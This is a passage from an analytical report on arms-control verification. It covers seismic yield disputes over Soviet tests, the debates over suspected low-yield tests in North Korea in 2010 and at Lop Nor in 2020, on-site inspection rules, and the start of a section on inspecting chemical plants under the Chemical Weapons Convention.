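They also checked the correction against evidence from outside seismology. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large Soviet tests in the Arctic before 1976 were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 to 0.4 lowered the estimates to between 300 and 500 kilotons, which agreed with the CIA's estimates for the warheads the Soviet Union was then deploying.

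Combining the two published formulas gives a sense of how much depended on this one number.

| Correction subtracted from mb | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

The government kept its own formula secret, so its estimates will have differed somewhat from these.

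Choosing a low correction in effect lowered the alarm threshold. That made a missed violation less likely, but with a correction of 0.2, any Soviet test above about 81 kilotons would get an estimate above 150 kilotons. A technical panel thus made a choice that Ericsson had reserved for politicians, and few outsiders could see it because it was built into the measurement.

### Random error and bias

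Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low, so more data reduces it. According to OTA, magnitudes from individual stations typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units. Correcting for the ground under each station reduces this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging over many stations reduces it further.

Combining different types of wave helps too. American officials usually described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of 2, which means that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, their combined factor is

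F = K^(1/√Z).

Three methods with a factor of 2 therefore have a combined factor of 1.5, which narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons.

Bias pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. If analysts use the wrong formula for Semipalatinsk, readings from a hundred more stations will make their estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Evernden and Marsh faced this problem. Even with their correction of 0.45, the largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, with a standard error of only 5 to 10. That average is well above the limit, but the small error assumed that the formula was exactly right, and they thought a slight fault in the formula or unusual rock at the site was a more likely explanation than cheating. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a different calibration with a correction of 0.35. In their calculations,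 which OTA published, the six largest tests at the site from 1976 to 1986 averaged 153 kilotons from P waves alone and 150 with surface waves included. Both groups rejected the charge of cheating, but their averages for the largest tests differed by more than 20 kilotons, and more readings of the same kind could not have shown which was right.

A state cannot count on random error to hide a violation. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of appearing to be 600 or more. A state could exploit a bias that it knew about and the monitor did not, but the bias at Semipalatinsk made Soviet tests look larger, which would not have helped hide a violation. Defense Department witnesses nevertheless told Congress in 1987 that the United States could not rule out occasional Soviet tests of 300 to 450 kilotons.

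### Accusers and doubters

President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was "violating" the convention on biological weapons, had "almost certainly" violated the treaty on missile defences, and was "likely" to have violated the limit on test yields (Reagan Library, 1984). In an official finding quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, the government called the evidence on yields ambiguous and acknowledged that it had reached no definitive conclusion, but still found a likely violation. Some people outside the government expressed no such doubt, and *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, treated Soviet violations as a fact.

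The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk rose from a magnitude of 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 in later years. If the Soviet Union had tested right up to the limit at first, they argued, the later tests must have exceeded it. But the seismic record did not establish that the early tests were at the limit, and OTA noted other explanations for the rise. A similar rise had occurred at the site in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

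The accusers also cited surface damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that one explosion had cracked and lowered the ground much more than earlier tests within the limit had. However, such damage also depends on how deep the bomb was buried and on the rock above it.

Some of the doubters worked for the US government. Internal documents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, reported no evidence of cheating, and its director told Congress the same in 1985. British seismologists also estimated lower yields than their American colleagues because they allowed better for the geology. In October 1985 Reagan repeated the charge in a letter to Prime Minister Thatcher (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, 1985) and wrote that American experts had shared the evidence with British ones. According to Ifft, these "yield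 wars" went on for years before people accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

In 1988 OTA concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. If analysts used a correction smaller than 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when OTA applied the same method. A monitor should expect this when two countries test up to the limit, because random error will make about half of all tests conducted at exactly 150 kilotons appear slightly larger. OTA therefore advised judging the whole pattern of tests instead of picking out the highest estimates.

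The government had meanwhile raised its correction several times, but it did not withdraw the charge. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to explain the charge. He answered that the United States called a violation likely because it could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying. This was a serious error, because a government that has not calibrated its instrument does not know whether a high reading comes from a violation or from the instrument, and that uncertainty is a reason to withhold an accusation. Calling the violation "likely" did not solve the problem, since nobody could soundly estimate the probability without knowing the size of the bias.

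Van der Vink and Paine go further, arguing that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that promoted such a ban, so their account is partisan. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote, soon after leaving office, that opponents of a ban welcomed long talks about monitoring techniques that would be useless once all tests were illegal.

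### Measuring yields on site

The former official had in mind CORRTEX, a technique that the Reagan administration wanted to use instead of distant seismic stations. Before a test, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and shortens the cable, and the rate of shortening indicates the yield.

Officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. OTA estimated that seismic methods could already achieve a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 at Soviet sites by combining several types of wave, and would match CORRTEX once the sites were calibrated. Near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance from the bomb to the crushed end of the cable would change the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons.

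Private scientists reached the Soviet test site before American officials did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations around the site. Arms Control Wonk credits this project with prompting the two governments to act. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site, on 17 August in Nevada and on 14 September at Semipalatinsk.

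The Soviet test gave American analysts their first yield measurement at Semipalatinsk that did not rely on P waves. They could compare it with the magnitude that distant stations recorded for the same explosion and adjust the formula that converts magnitude to yield. The new calibration also applied to older tests in the same kind of rock, so it could help settle past accusations. The Soviet Union also supplied the yields of five earlier tests. The US government refused to publish any of the six yields, although van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had given permission.

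CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports at the time. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department replied that the test was within the limit. This was reasonable, because the method's error is large enough that a test below 150 kilotons could easily give readings of 155 to 163. American officials had failed to allow for the same kind of error when judging Soviet tests.

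The experiments indicated that US intelligence had systematically overestimated Soviet yields, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Later comparisons also support the higher correction. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) found that a formula made for Semipalatinsk closely fits the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. However, those yields come from the accused side. Ifft writes that it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident.

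The two countries completed a new verification protocol in 1990. It requires each side to announce its tests in advance and gives the other side the following rights:

- for tests above 35 kilotons, to inspect the site;
- for tests above 50 kilotons, to measure the yield from a hole drilled near the bomb;
- for specified tests, to record the signals at three seismic stations inside the testing country.

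These thresholds are far below 150 kilotons, so monitors would not have to wait for a suspicious test before taking measurements. The protocol, published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, also counts explosions within a two-kilometre circle and a tenth of a second as one test, which makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a large explosion into smaller ones.

The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October. Soviet monitors later measured two American tests under the protocol, but there were no more Soviet tests for the Americans to measure.

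## Three disputed small events: Novaya Zemlya 1997, North Korea 2010 and Lop Nor 2020

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the Soviet explosions of the 1970s and 1980s were nuclear tests and argued only about their size. Under a complete ban, disputes are about much smaller events, and it may be unclear whether there was a test at all. Three tremors near nuclear test sites have led governments or scientists to suspect a secret test. The suspicion about the Russian site at Novaya Zemlya was discredited within three months, but the disputes about North Korea and China are still unresolved.

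### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Because satellites had also shown activity at the site that month, American officials suspected a secret test, and newspapers reported their suspicion by the end of August. Russia, which had signed the test ban a year earlier, said the tremor was an earthquake.

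The tremor's location was the strongest evidence that it was not a nuclear test. Seismologists used arrival times from more stations to place the source under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. Recordings from a station in northern Finland also showed that the 1997 tremor had much stronger S waves relative to its P waves than a 1990 Soviet nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. Analysts later found a smaller tremor that came from about the same place roughly four hours after the first and looked like an aftershock.

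In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had found that the tremor was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the site. The panel would not say for certain that it was an earthquake, though most seismologists who studied the records thought so. The activity at the site was weak evidence for the accusation. Russia still used the site for experiments that the treaty allows, so some activity was likely whenever a tremor happened nearby.

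### Radioactive gas over East Asia

The North Korean case began in May 2010, when four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon and its decay products. Fission produces radioactive xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can therefore seep out of an underground test chamber and drift for hundreds of kilometres. In 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish radiochemist, argued that the detected material came from a small North Korean nuclear test.

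The workshop slides *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (Richards, 2015) reproduce De Geer's measurements. The most striking came from Geojin, in South Korea near the border, where the air on 13 May contained about 10 millibecquerels of xenon-135 per cubic metre and 2.5 of xenon-133. Xenon-135 loses half its radioactivity in about nine hours and xenon-133 in about five days, so once the gas has escaped from the other fission products, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 halves roughly every ten hours. A ratio of four to one therefore pointed to very recent fission.

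Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon. De Geer answered that stations at Okinawa in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia had also detected barium-140, and argued that only a sudden nuclear event could explain it.

The argument had some weak points. Only Geojin clearly detected xenon-135, and De Geer had to estimate the hours when the station collected that sample. His yield estimate also did not come from the gas. No seismic station had reported an explosion, so after telephone advice from NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, he inferred that the test must have been below 50 tonnes of TNT, or up to about 200 tonnes if North Korea had partly muffled it.

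The dates were also a problem. De Geer at first proposed two tests, one in mid-April and one around 11 May, because the xenon ratios did not fit a single explosion. De Geer (2013) later conceded, in *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, that the dates from the xenon and from the airborne particles agreed only at the edges of their uncertainties. He tried to reconcile them using a North Korean announcement of 12 May 2010, which reported a nuclear fusion experiment a month earlier. Another group dated the fission to between 09:00 on 11 May and 13:00 on 13 May, universal time, a 52-hour window narrow enough to guide a search for the explosion itself.

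### Searching old records with a template

Ordinary detection software looks for a sudden rise in ground motion. Template matching looks for a signal of a particular shape, and it can find one that is weaker than the background noise. The analyst takes a station's recording of a known explosion, the template, and slides it along a later recording from the same station. At each moment a computer calculates the correlation between the two:

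CC = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²),

where x is the template and y is the stretch of new recording beneath it. The result is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The method works because waves from two explosions in nearly the same place pass through the same rock and arrive with nearly the same wiggles, even if one explosion is far smaller. The size of the match also gives a magnitude:

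magnitude of new event = magnitude of template + log₁₀(Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ²).

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, used this method to check De Geer's claim. They used North Korea's announced tests of 2006 and 2009 as templates. They then searched records from a station at Mudanjiang in northeastern China, about 370 km from the test site, covering the five days De Geer had proposed, 14 to 16 April and 10 to 11 May 2010.

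They first checked that the method could find a known test. With the 2006 explosion as the template, the 2009 explosion stood out clearly, with a correlation of 0.20, although the two explosions were 2.6 km apart. On the five suspect days, the correlation never rose above 0.07. A real explosion should also have matched both templates at the same moment, but the closest peaks from the two templates were 41 seconds apart.

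From this they calculated that any explosion near the earlier tests had a magnitude of at most 1.15 on the April days and 1.39 on the May days. By their formula, mb = 4.25 + 0.75 log Y with Y in kilotons, a magnitude of 1.39 corresponds to about 0.15 tonnes. They stated a more cautious limit of about one tonne, which applied only to an explosion in firm contact with the surrounding rock. That was still far below the 50 tonnes that De Geer thought could escape detection.

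The 50-tonne figure described what a network could reliably detect in routine monitoring. Schaff and colleagues looked back at a few known days and one known place, had recordings of earlier explosions there, and could use a sensitive station outside the treaty network. Someone monitoring the whole world every day has none of these advantages.

Template matching can also produce very few false alarms. Schaff and colleagues cite a three-year search at a Japanese seismometer array in which a template from the 2006 test matched only the 2009 test. But the method's sensitivity depends on how close the new event is to the template event. Schaff and colleagues expected a separation of 10 km to make little difference, whereas a later study found that the smallest detectable magnitude could rise by up to one unit at 4 km or more. An increase of one unit would raise the May limit from 0.15 tonnes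 to about 3 tonnes. For explosions elsewhere in northeastern North Korea, Schaff and colleagues relied on ordinary detection, which worked down to about magnitude 2.

### One tremor, opposite verdicts

The search had ended at midnight on 11 May. Zhang and Wen's 2015 paper, *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010*, reported a tremor that occurred about nine minutes after that cutoff. They had searched April and May 2010 at seven Chinese stations within 200 km of the test site, using the 2009 and 2013 nuclear tests as templates. Their version of template matching adds up the correlations from all the stations for each possible location, which reveals signals too weak to see at any one station.

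Zhang and Wen placed the tremor less than 1 km from the 2009 test and gave it a magnitude of 1.44. To identify its cause, they compared its P/S ratios at their best station with those of two nuclear tests and three earthquakes. The nuclear tests' ratios differed from the earthquakes' above 2 hertz, but the tremor's did so only above 5 hertz. They argued that this was to be expected, because small explosions differ from earthquakes at higher frequencies than large explosions do. They concluded that the tremor was a nuclear test with a yield of 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.8. De Geer had suggested 50 to 200 tonnes, and they thought partial muffling might explain the difference. They found no sign of a test in April.

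Nobody seriously disputes that there was a tremor, but Kim, Richards and colleagues disagreed with Zhang and Wen about its cause. In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues found the tremor's signal at five stations of a separate Chinese network called Dongbei, and put the probability of five such matches occurring by chance at about one in 80 billion. They also explained that Mudanjiang would probably have missed the tremor even if the earlier search had run ten minutes longer, because waves from another event were passing through at the time.

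Kim and colleagues used more reference events than Zhang and Wen and classified events with an explicit rule. They took 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions recorded at Mudanjiang, most of them within about 200 km of the test site, and looked for the combination of P/S ratios that best separated the two groups. The best combination, which used four frequencies between 6 and 9 hertz, classified all 24 events correctly and had an estimated error rate of 0.57 percent. Applied to the Dongbei recordings, the rule classified the nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009 as explosions and the 2010 tremor as an earthquake.

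They then read Zhang and Wen's measurements off a published graph and applied a version of the rule to them. The tremor again fell among the earthquakes. They also responded to the argument that small explosions look different. Their reference set included four chemical explosions of 1 to 2 tonnes, comparable in magnitude to the tremor, and all four had higher P/S ratios.

The result is weak because it depends on applying a rule from one set of stations to another. Kim and colleagues had no Dongbei recordings of earthquakes, and the only explosions they could check there had signals at least 300 times as strong as the tremor's. When they built a second rule from a temporary array in the same region and tried it on the Mudanjiang recordings, it mistook about half of the 12 earthquakes for explosions. The Mudanjiang rule missed two of four explosions when they applied it to the array. They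 blamed poor recordings and too few reference events, which is plausible, but an error rate of 0.57 percent at one station is clearly a poor guide to the error rate at another. They called their conclusion preliminary and said they did not have rigorous evidence of an earthquake.

They also disagreed with Zhang and Wen about the location, placing the tremor 4 to 10 km southwest of the 2009 test. That distance would explain why the tremor did not match the template at stations of the treaty's own network, the IMS. Other seismologists had pointed out that a tremor within 1 km of the earlier test should have matched.

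Kim and colleagues had hoped to repeat the work with earthquakes and explosions recorded by the Dongbei network itself. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) comes close to that plan. The study used software to find reference events in the network's records and satellite images to help verify them. It classified the tremor as a small explosion and located it within 2 km of the 2009 test. The useful discriminants varied with magnitude, background noise and station, so the study recommends judging an event separately at each station.

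| Study | Stations | Reference events | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaff and colleagues | One, 370 km away | Two nuclear tests as templates | No explosion above about a tonne on five days that end nine minutes before the tremor |
| Zhang and Wen | Seven within 200 km, one of them for P/S ratios | Two nuclear tests, three earthquakes | Explosion of 2.9 tonnes, under 1 km from the 2009 test |
| Kim and colleagues | Dongbei network, with a rule from Mudanjiang | 12 explosions, 12 earthquakes | Probably an earthquake, 4 to 10 km away |
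| *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* | Dongbei network | Events from the network's own records, verified with satellite images | Small explosion, within 2 km |

The 2025 study addresses the main gap in the work of Kim and colleagues and makes an explosion more credible than it was in 2016. But the verdict has now changed twice with the choice of reference events, which suggests that the signal is too weak to support a firm verdict. Zhang and Wen's margin of 0.8 tonnes for the yield is also much too narrow, because Kim and colleagues thought that an explosion of this magnitude would be about one tonne, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of five.

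The timing of the tremor is some evidence against an innocent cause. Kim and colleagues searched two years of records from the temporary array for similar signals and found none near the test site. If such a tremor happens there once in two years, there is about a 0.3 percent chance of one in a given 52-hour window. This figure is rough because the template was weak and the search could have missed other tremors. The tremor also came just after the two days in May that De Geer had originally proposed.

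Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, considered the hypothesis of a test reasonable but did not accept it. He explained in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) that the objections were largely about method. In The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?*, he used the Scottish legal verdict "not proven". 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) found that satellite images from 2009 to 2011 added to the suspicion but were inconclusive.

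A similar tremor today would be even harder to interpret. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since North Korea began testing, and that they link these earthquakes to the tests. The average is about 70 a year. If they occurred at random, a 52-hour window would contain at least one about a third of the time, so a tremor falling within that window would mean very little.

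### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it to avoid detection. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban. In 2019 the State Department had written only that China "probably" carried out nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

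Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented some of the evidence on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the Lop Nor test site in western China, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw saw very little chance that it was anything but "a singular explosion", according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* adds that he ruled out mining blasts and called the data "entirely not consistent with an earthquake".

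China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before making the accusation. A political motive is a reason to examine the published evidence closely, but it does not make the accusation false.

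On 6 February Robert Floyd, executive secretary of the CTBTO, the treaty organisation in Vienna, said that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. But on 17 February the CTBTO reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 universal time on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify explosions, and Floyd said that the cause could not be determined with confidence from these data alone.

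Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation changed its account. The statements are compatible, since a tremor can be too small to show the characteristics of an explosion, but the earlier statement was easy to misread. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez cited the earlier statement to support their own finding that there had been no seismic event at the site.

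Two events do not fit easily with "a singular explosion". Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that paired jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. A collapse would happen where the explosion did, but the coordinates CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 km apart. So either the events had separate sources or the coordinates are off by tens of kilometres. Osugi puts both points more than 100 km from the test site.

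NORSAR also found a small signal from the region at 09:18, but could not locate it precisely. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as they would be in an explosion. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the accusation, and cautioned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when there is only one high-quality station. This caution is well founded, since single-station P/S ratios were unreliable even in the American recordings made within 250 km of the source.

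Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst who had supported the case for a North Korean test in 2010, was more sceptical about the 2020 event. Wright told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the shaking. In Wright's view, the published signal did not show that the source was an explosion, that any explosion was nuclear, or that it took place at the test site. The US government may have secret evidence on all three points, but Yeaw declined to say when a reporter asked (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

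### How much a cavity can hide

DiNanno accused China of using decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The explosion then puts less pressure on the surrounding rock, so less of its energy turns into seismic waves. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried this before the test ban.

Liang takes the best published figures for decoupling from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences. The most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The report estimated a factor of only 20 to 40 for other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suitable for decoupling because of its salt lake, but according to Liang, China carried out its known underground tests there in granite and other kinds of rock. The lower factors are therefore probably more relevant.

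NORSAR estimated that an ordinary explosion would have needed a yield equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT to produce the June 2020 signal. The formula that Schaff and colleagues used for North Korea gives 10 tonnes for magnitude 2.75. Multiplying these yields by the published decoupling factors gives the size of explosion that decoupling could have hidden.

| Apparent yield | Actual yield if decoupled in rock | Actual yield if decoupled in salt, at most |
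|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 60–120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300–600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The same signal could therefore come from a small chemical blast, a nuclear test of several hundred tonnes or an earthquake. The military value of a nuclear test depends partly on its yield. The National Academies thought that tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help a country improve its designs for more advanced weapons.

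Decoupling also weakens the limit on the size of any North Korean test in 2010. Schaff and colleagues ruled out explosions above about a tonne, but only those in firm contact with the rock. Based on published decoupling factors, the signal from a fully decoupled test of 20 to 40 tonnes in rock could have stayed below that limit.

Once an accuser assumes decoupling, the weakness of a signal no longer counts against the accusation. Almost any small tremor near a test site could then be a muffled test, and small tremors are common. A credible accusation therefore needs other evidence, such as radioactive gas. Osugi points out that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material for June 2020. The lack of an announced detection proves little, because a small, well-sealed test may release too little gas to detect, but it means the public case depends on a weak seismic signal.

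Kim and colleagues note that muffled (decoupled) explosions usually have even higher P/S ratios than ordinary ones, so muffling does not necessarily make an explosion look like an earthquake. The difficulties are getting a recording clear enough to measure the ratio and knowing what a decoupled explosion looks like in that kind of rock.

American scientists are trying to fill the gap in reference data. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel at its Nevada site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the experiment aimed to improve the detection of decoupled explosions, and that scientists will use the data to test their models and refine algorithms. The results may help with future cases but are less likely to settle the accusation against China, because the ground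 at Lop Nor differs from that in Nevada and there is still only one good recording.

### Other evidence from Lop Nor

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They rightly called this inconclusive, because a test could have taken place in another part of the large site, and a small explosion deep underground might not leave a mark on the surface.

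They also searched public catalogues for seismic events. The US Geological Survey listed a magnitude 4.1 event that day, but about 200 km from the site. It was evidently the same event that Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found in the Vienna bulletin at 10:38 universal time, more than an hour after the disputed signal. Kitov considered the event too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test.

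Kitov reprocessed three days of IMS data, 21 to 23 June 2020, using 76 earlier events from the region as templates. The Vienna bulletin listed only one event in the area for those days. Kitov's automatic search found 30, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places with known seismic activity, and 20 of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 universal time, which suggested to Kitov that mining and other industry had caused many of them.

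Kitov did not identify the pair at 09:18, and human analysts had not reviewed the list. Each station could flag a possible match once a minute, and Kitov kept only matches that were consistent across stations. The search still shows how many innocent events of this size there may be. With 12 events in one day, it is not surprising to find one on the date of an alleged test.

Larger events near Lop Nor are easier to judge. On 27 February 2022, stations across central Asia recorded a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared these recordings with those of past events and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes more closely than earlier nuclear tests. The 2020 signal is far weaker, and there are fewer recordings to compare.

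China could probably improve the evidence. Its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, but most of the data are closed to foreigners. Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have relevant recordings and suggested encouraging China to share them. Data from stations closer to the source transformed the North Korean debate but did not end it. But China has a poor record on sharing. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the State Department complained in 2020 that China had been blocking the treaty organisation's access to its monitoring stations.

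### Why nobody can inspect

Under the test-ban treaty, a state that suspects a test is expected to ask the other state for an explanation first if it can, but it may go straight to requesting an on-site inspection. It can base the request on IMS data, on technical evidence it has lawfully collected itself, or on both. The seismic signal recorded in Kazakhstan could therefore support a request.

Because approval takes at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 votes, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. Inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request and could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. Their first progress report would be due within 25 days, and the inspection would then continue unless a majority of the whole council voted to stop it. Drilling would need a separate majority vote.

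The inspection area may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 km across. For a request about June 2020, one area could not contain both of the locations that the CTBTO published, so the accusing state would have to choose between them or pick another area based on its own evidence.

Inspectors could measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or send vibrations into the ground, to look for a cavity or damaged rock. They could also collect gas and soil samples. A cavity alone would not prove a nuclear test, but radioactive debris from recent fission would be strong evidence. Kim and colleagues thought that conflicting seismic and radioactive evidence, as in North Korea, might be a good reason to request an inspection. Lewis thought an inspection could have settled the North Korean case.

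None of this can happen before the treaty enters into force, because until then there is no Executive Council to vote and no state has a legal duty to let inspectors in. The treaty organisation can already run its monitoring stations because their host countries have agreed to it. China, the United States and North Korea are among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty, and North Korea has not even signed it.

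States could still agree to inspections without the treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China allow visits to one another's test sites. But such visits would be most useful soon after a suspicious event. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after June 2020, when any xenon-133 had gone through nearly 400 half-lives. Inspectors arriving then would have found none of this gas, whose detection started the North Korean debate, and would have had to look for a cavity or longer-lived debris.

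## Inspecting chemical plants that also make legal products

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already visit chemical plants, whereas nobody can yet inspect a suspected nuclear test site under the test ban. The OPCW's inspectors can walk through the buildings, read the accounts and test the chemicals, but a lawful plant and an unlawful one may still look much the same inside because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose.

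Under Article II, a toxic chemical or one of its precursors counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or research, and holds only types and amounts that suit that purpose. A list of banned substances would have outlawed chemicals that industry uses in large quantities and missed poisons that nobody had made yet. *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2002 review by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, concluded that no list could cover every chemical that might pose a threat.

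Police may legally use the tear gas CS for riot control, but using it as a method of warfare is illegal. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), states must declare such agents but need not accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW cannot verify that only police use them.

The definition also covers chemicals that the Convention does not list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, an unlisted toxin first found in a frog and once studied as a possible painkiller. The director-general replied that any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)).

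### From purpose to tonnage

The Convention gives inspectors quantities to check, because inspectors cannot measure intentions. It lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, according to their usefulness in war and in commerce, and adds a fourth category for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. These plants matter because many could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. The table follows the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that expect an inspection.

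| Category | Typical use | Yearly amount that makes a site open to inspection | Minimum notice | Maximum inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons, with little or no other use | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Limited commercial use | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Large commercial use, but some past use in weapons | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
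| Unlisted organic chemicals | Ordinary industry | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Inspection thresholds are generally ten times the thresholds at which firms must declare a chemical, according to *Thresholds*, by NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the Convention. For most unlisted organic chemicals, however, both thresholds are 200 tonnes.

A plant that crosses one of these thresholds enters a pool from which the OPCW selects sites to inspect, but this does not place it under suspicion. The selection algorithm takes account of the apparent risk and the date of the last visit. In Britain, inspectors have returned to Schedule 1 sites every two to three years on average and to Schedule 2 sites every three to four.

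Tonnage is a crude measure of danger, according to *Verification* (2015), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers. A plant that makes insecticides could switch to making scheduled chemicals much more easily than one that makes urea, but the same 200-tonne threshold applies to both. A growing number of plants also make small amounts of very potent drugs, including opioids for anaesthesia and toxins for cancer treatment. Some of these plants may be highly relevant to the Convention but fall below the threshold.

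Governments have also interpreted the rules differently, mainly for plants that make mixtures or use biological processes, so some have not declared plants that others would. The advisers proposed exempting low-risk products such as soap and methanol and giving flexible plants a higher chance of selection for inspection. This would direct more inspections to the plants that are easiest to misuse, but it would not affect plants too small to be eligible for selection.

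### What inspectors do at a plant

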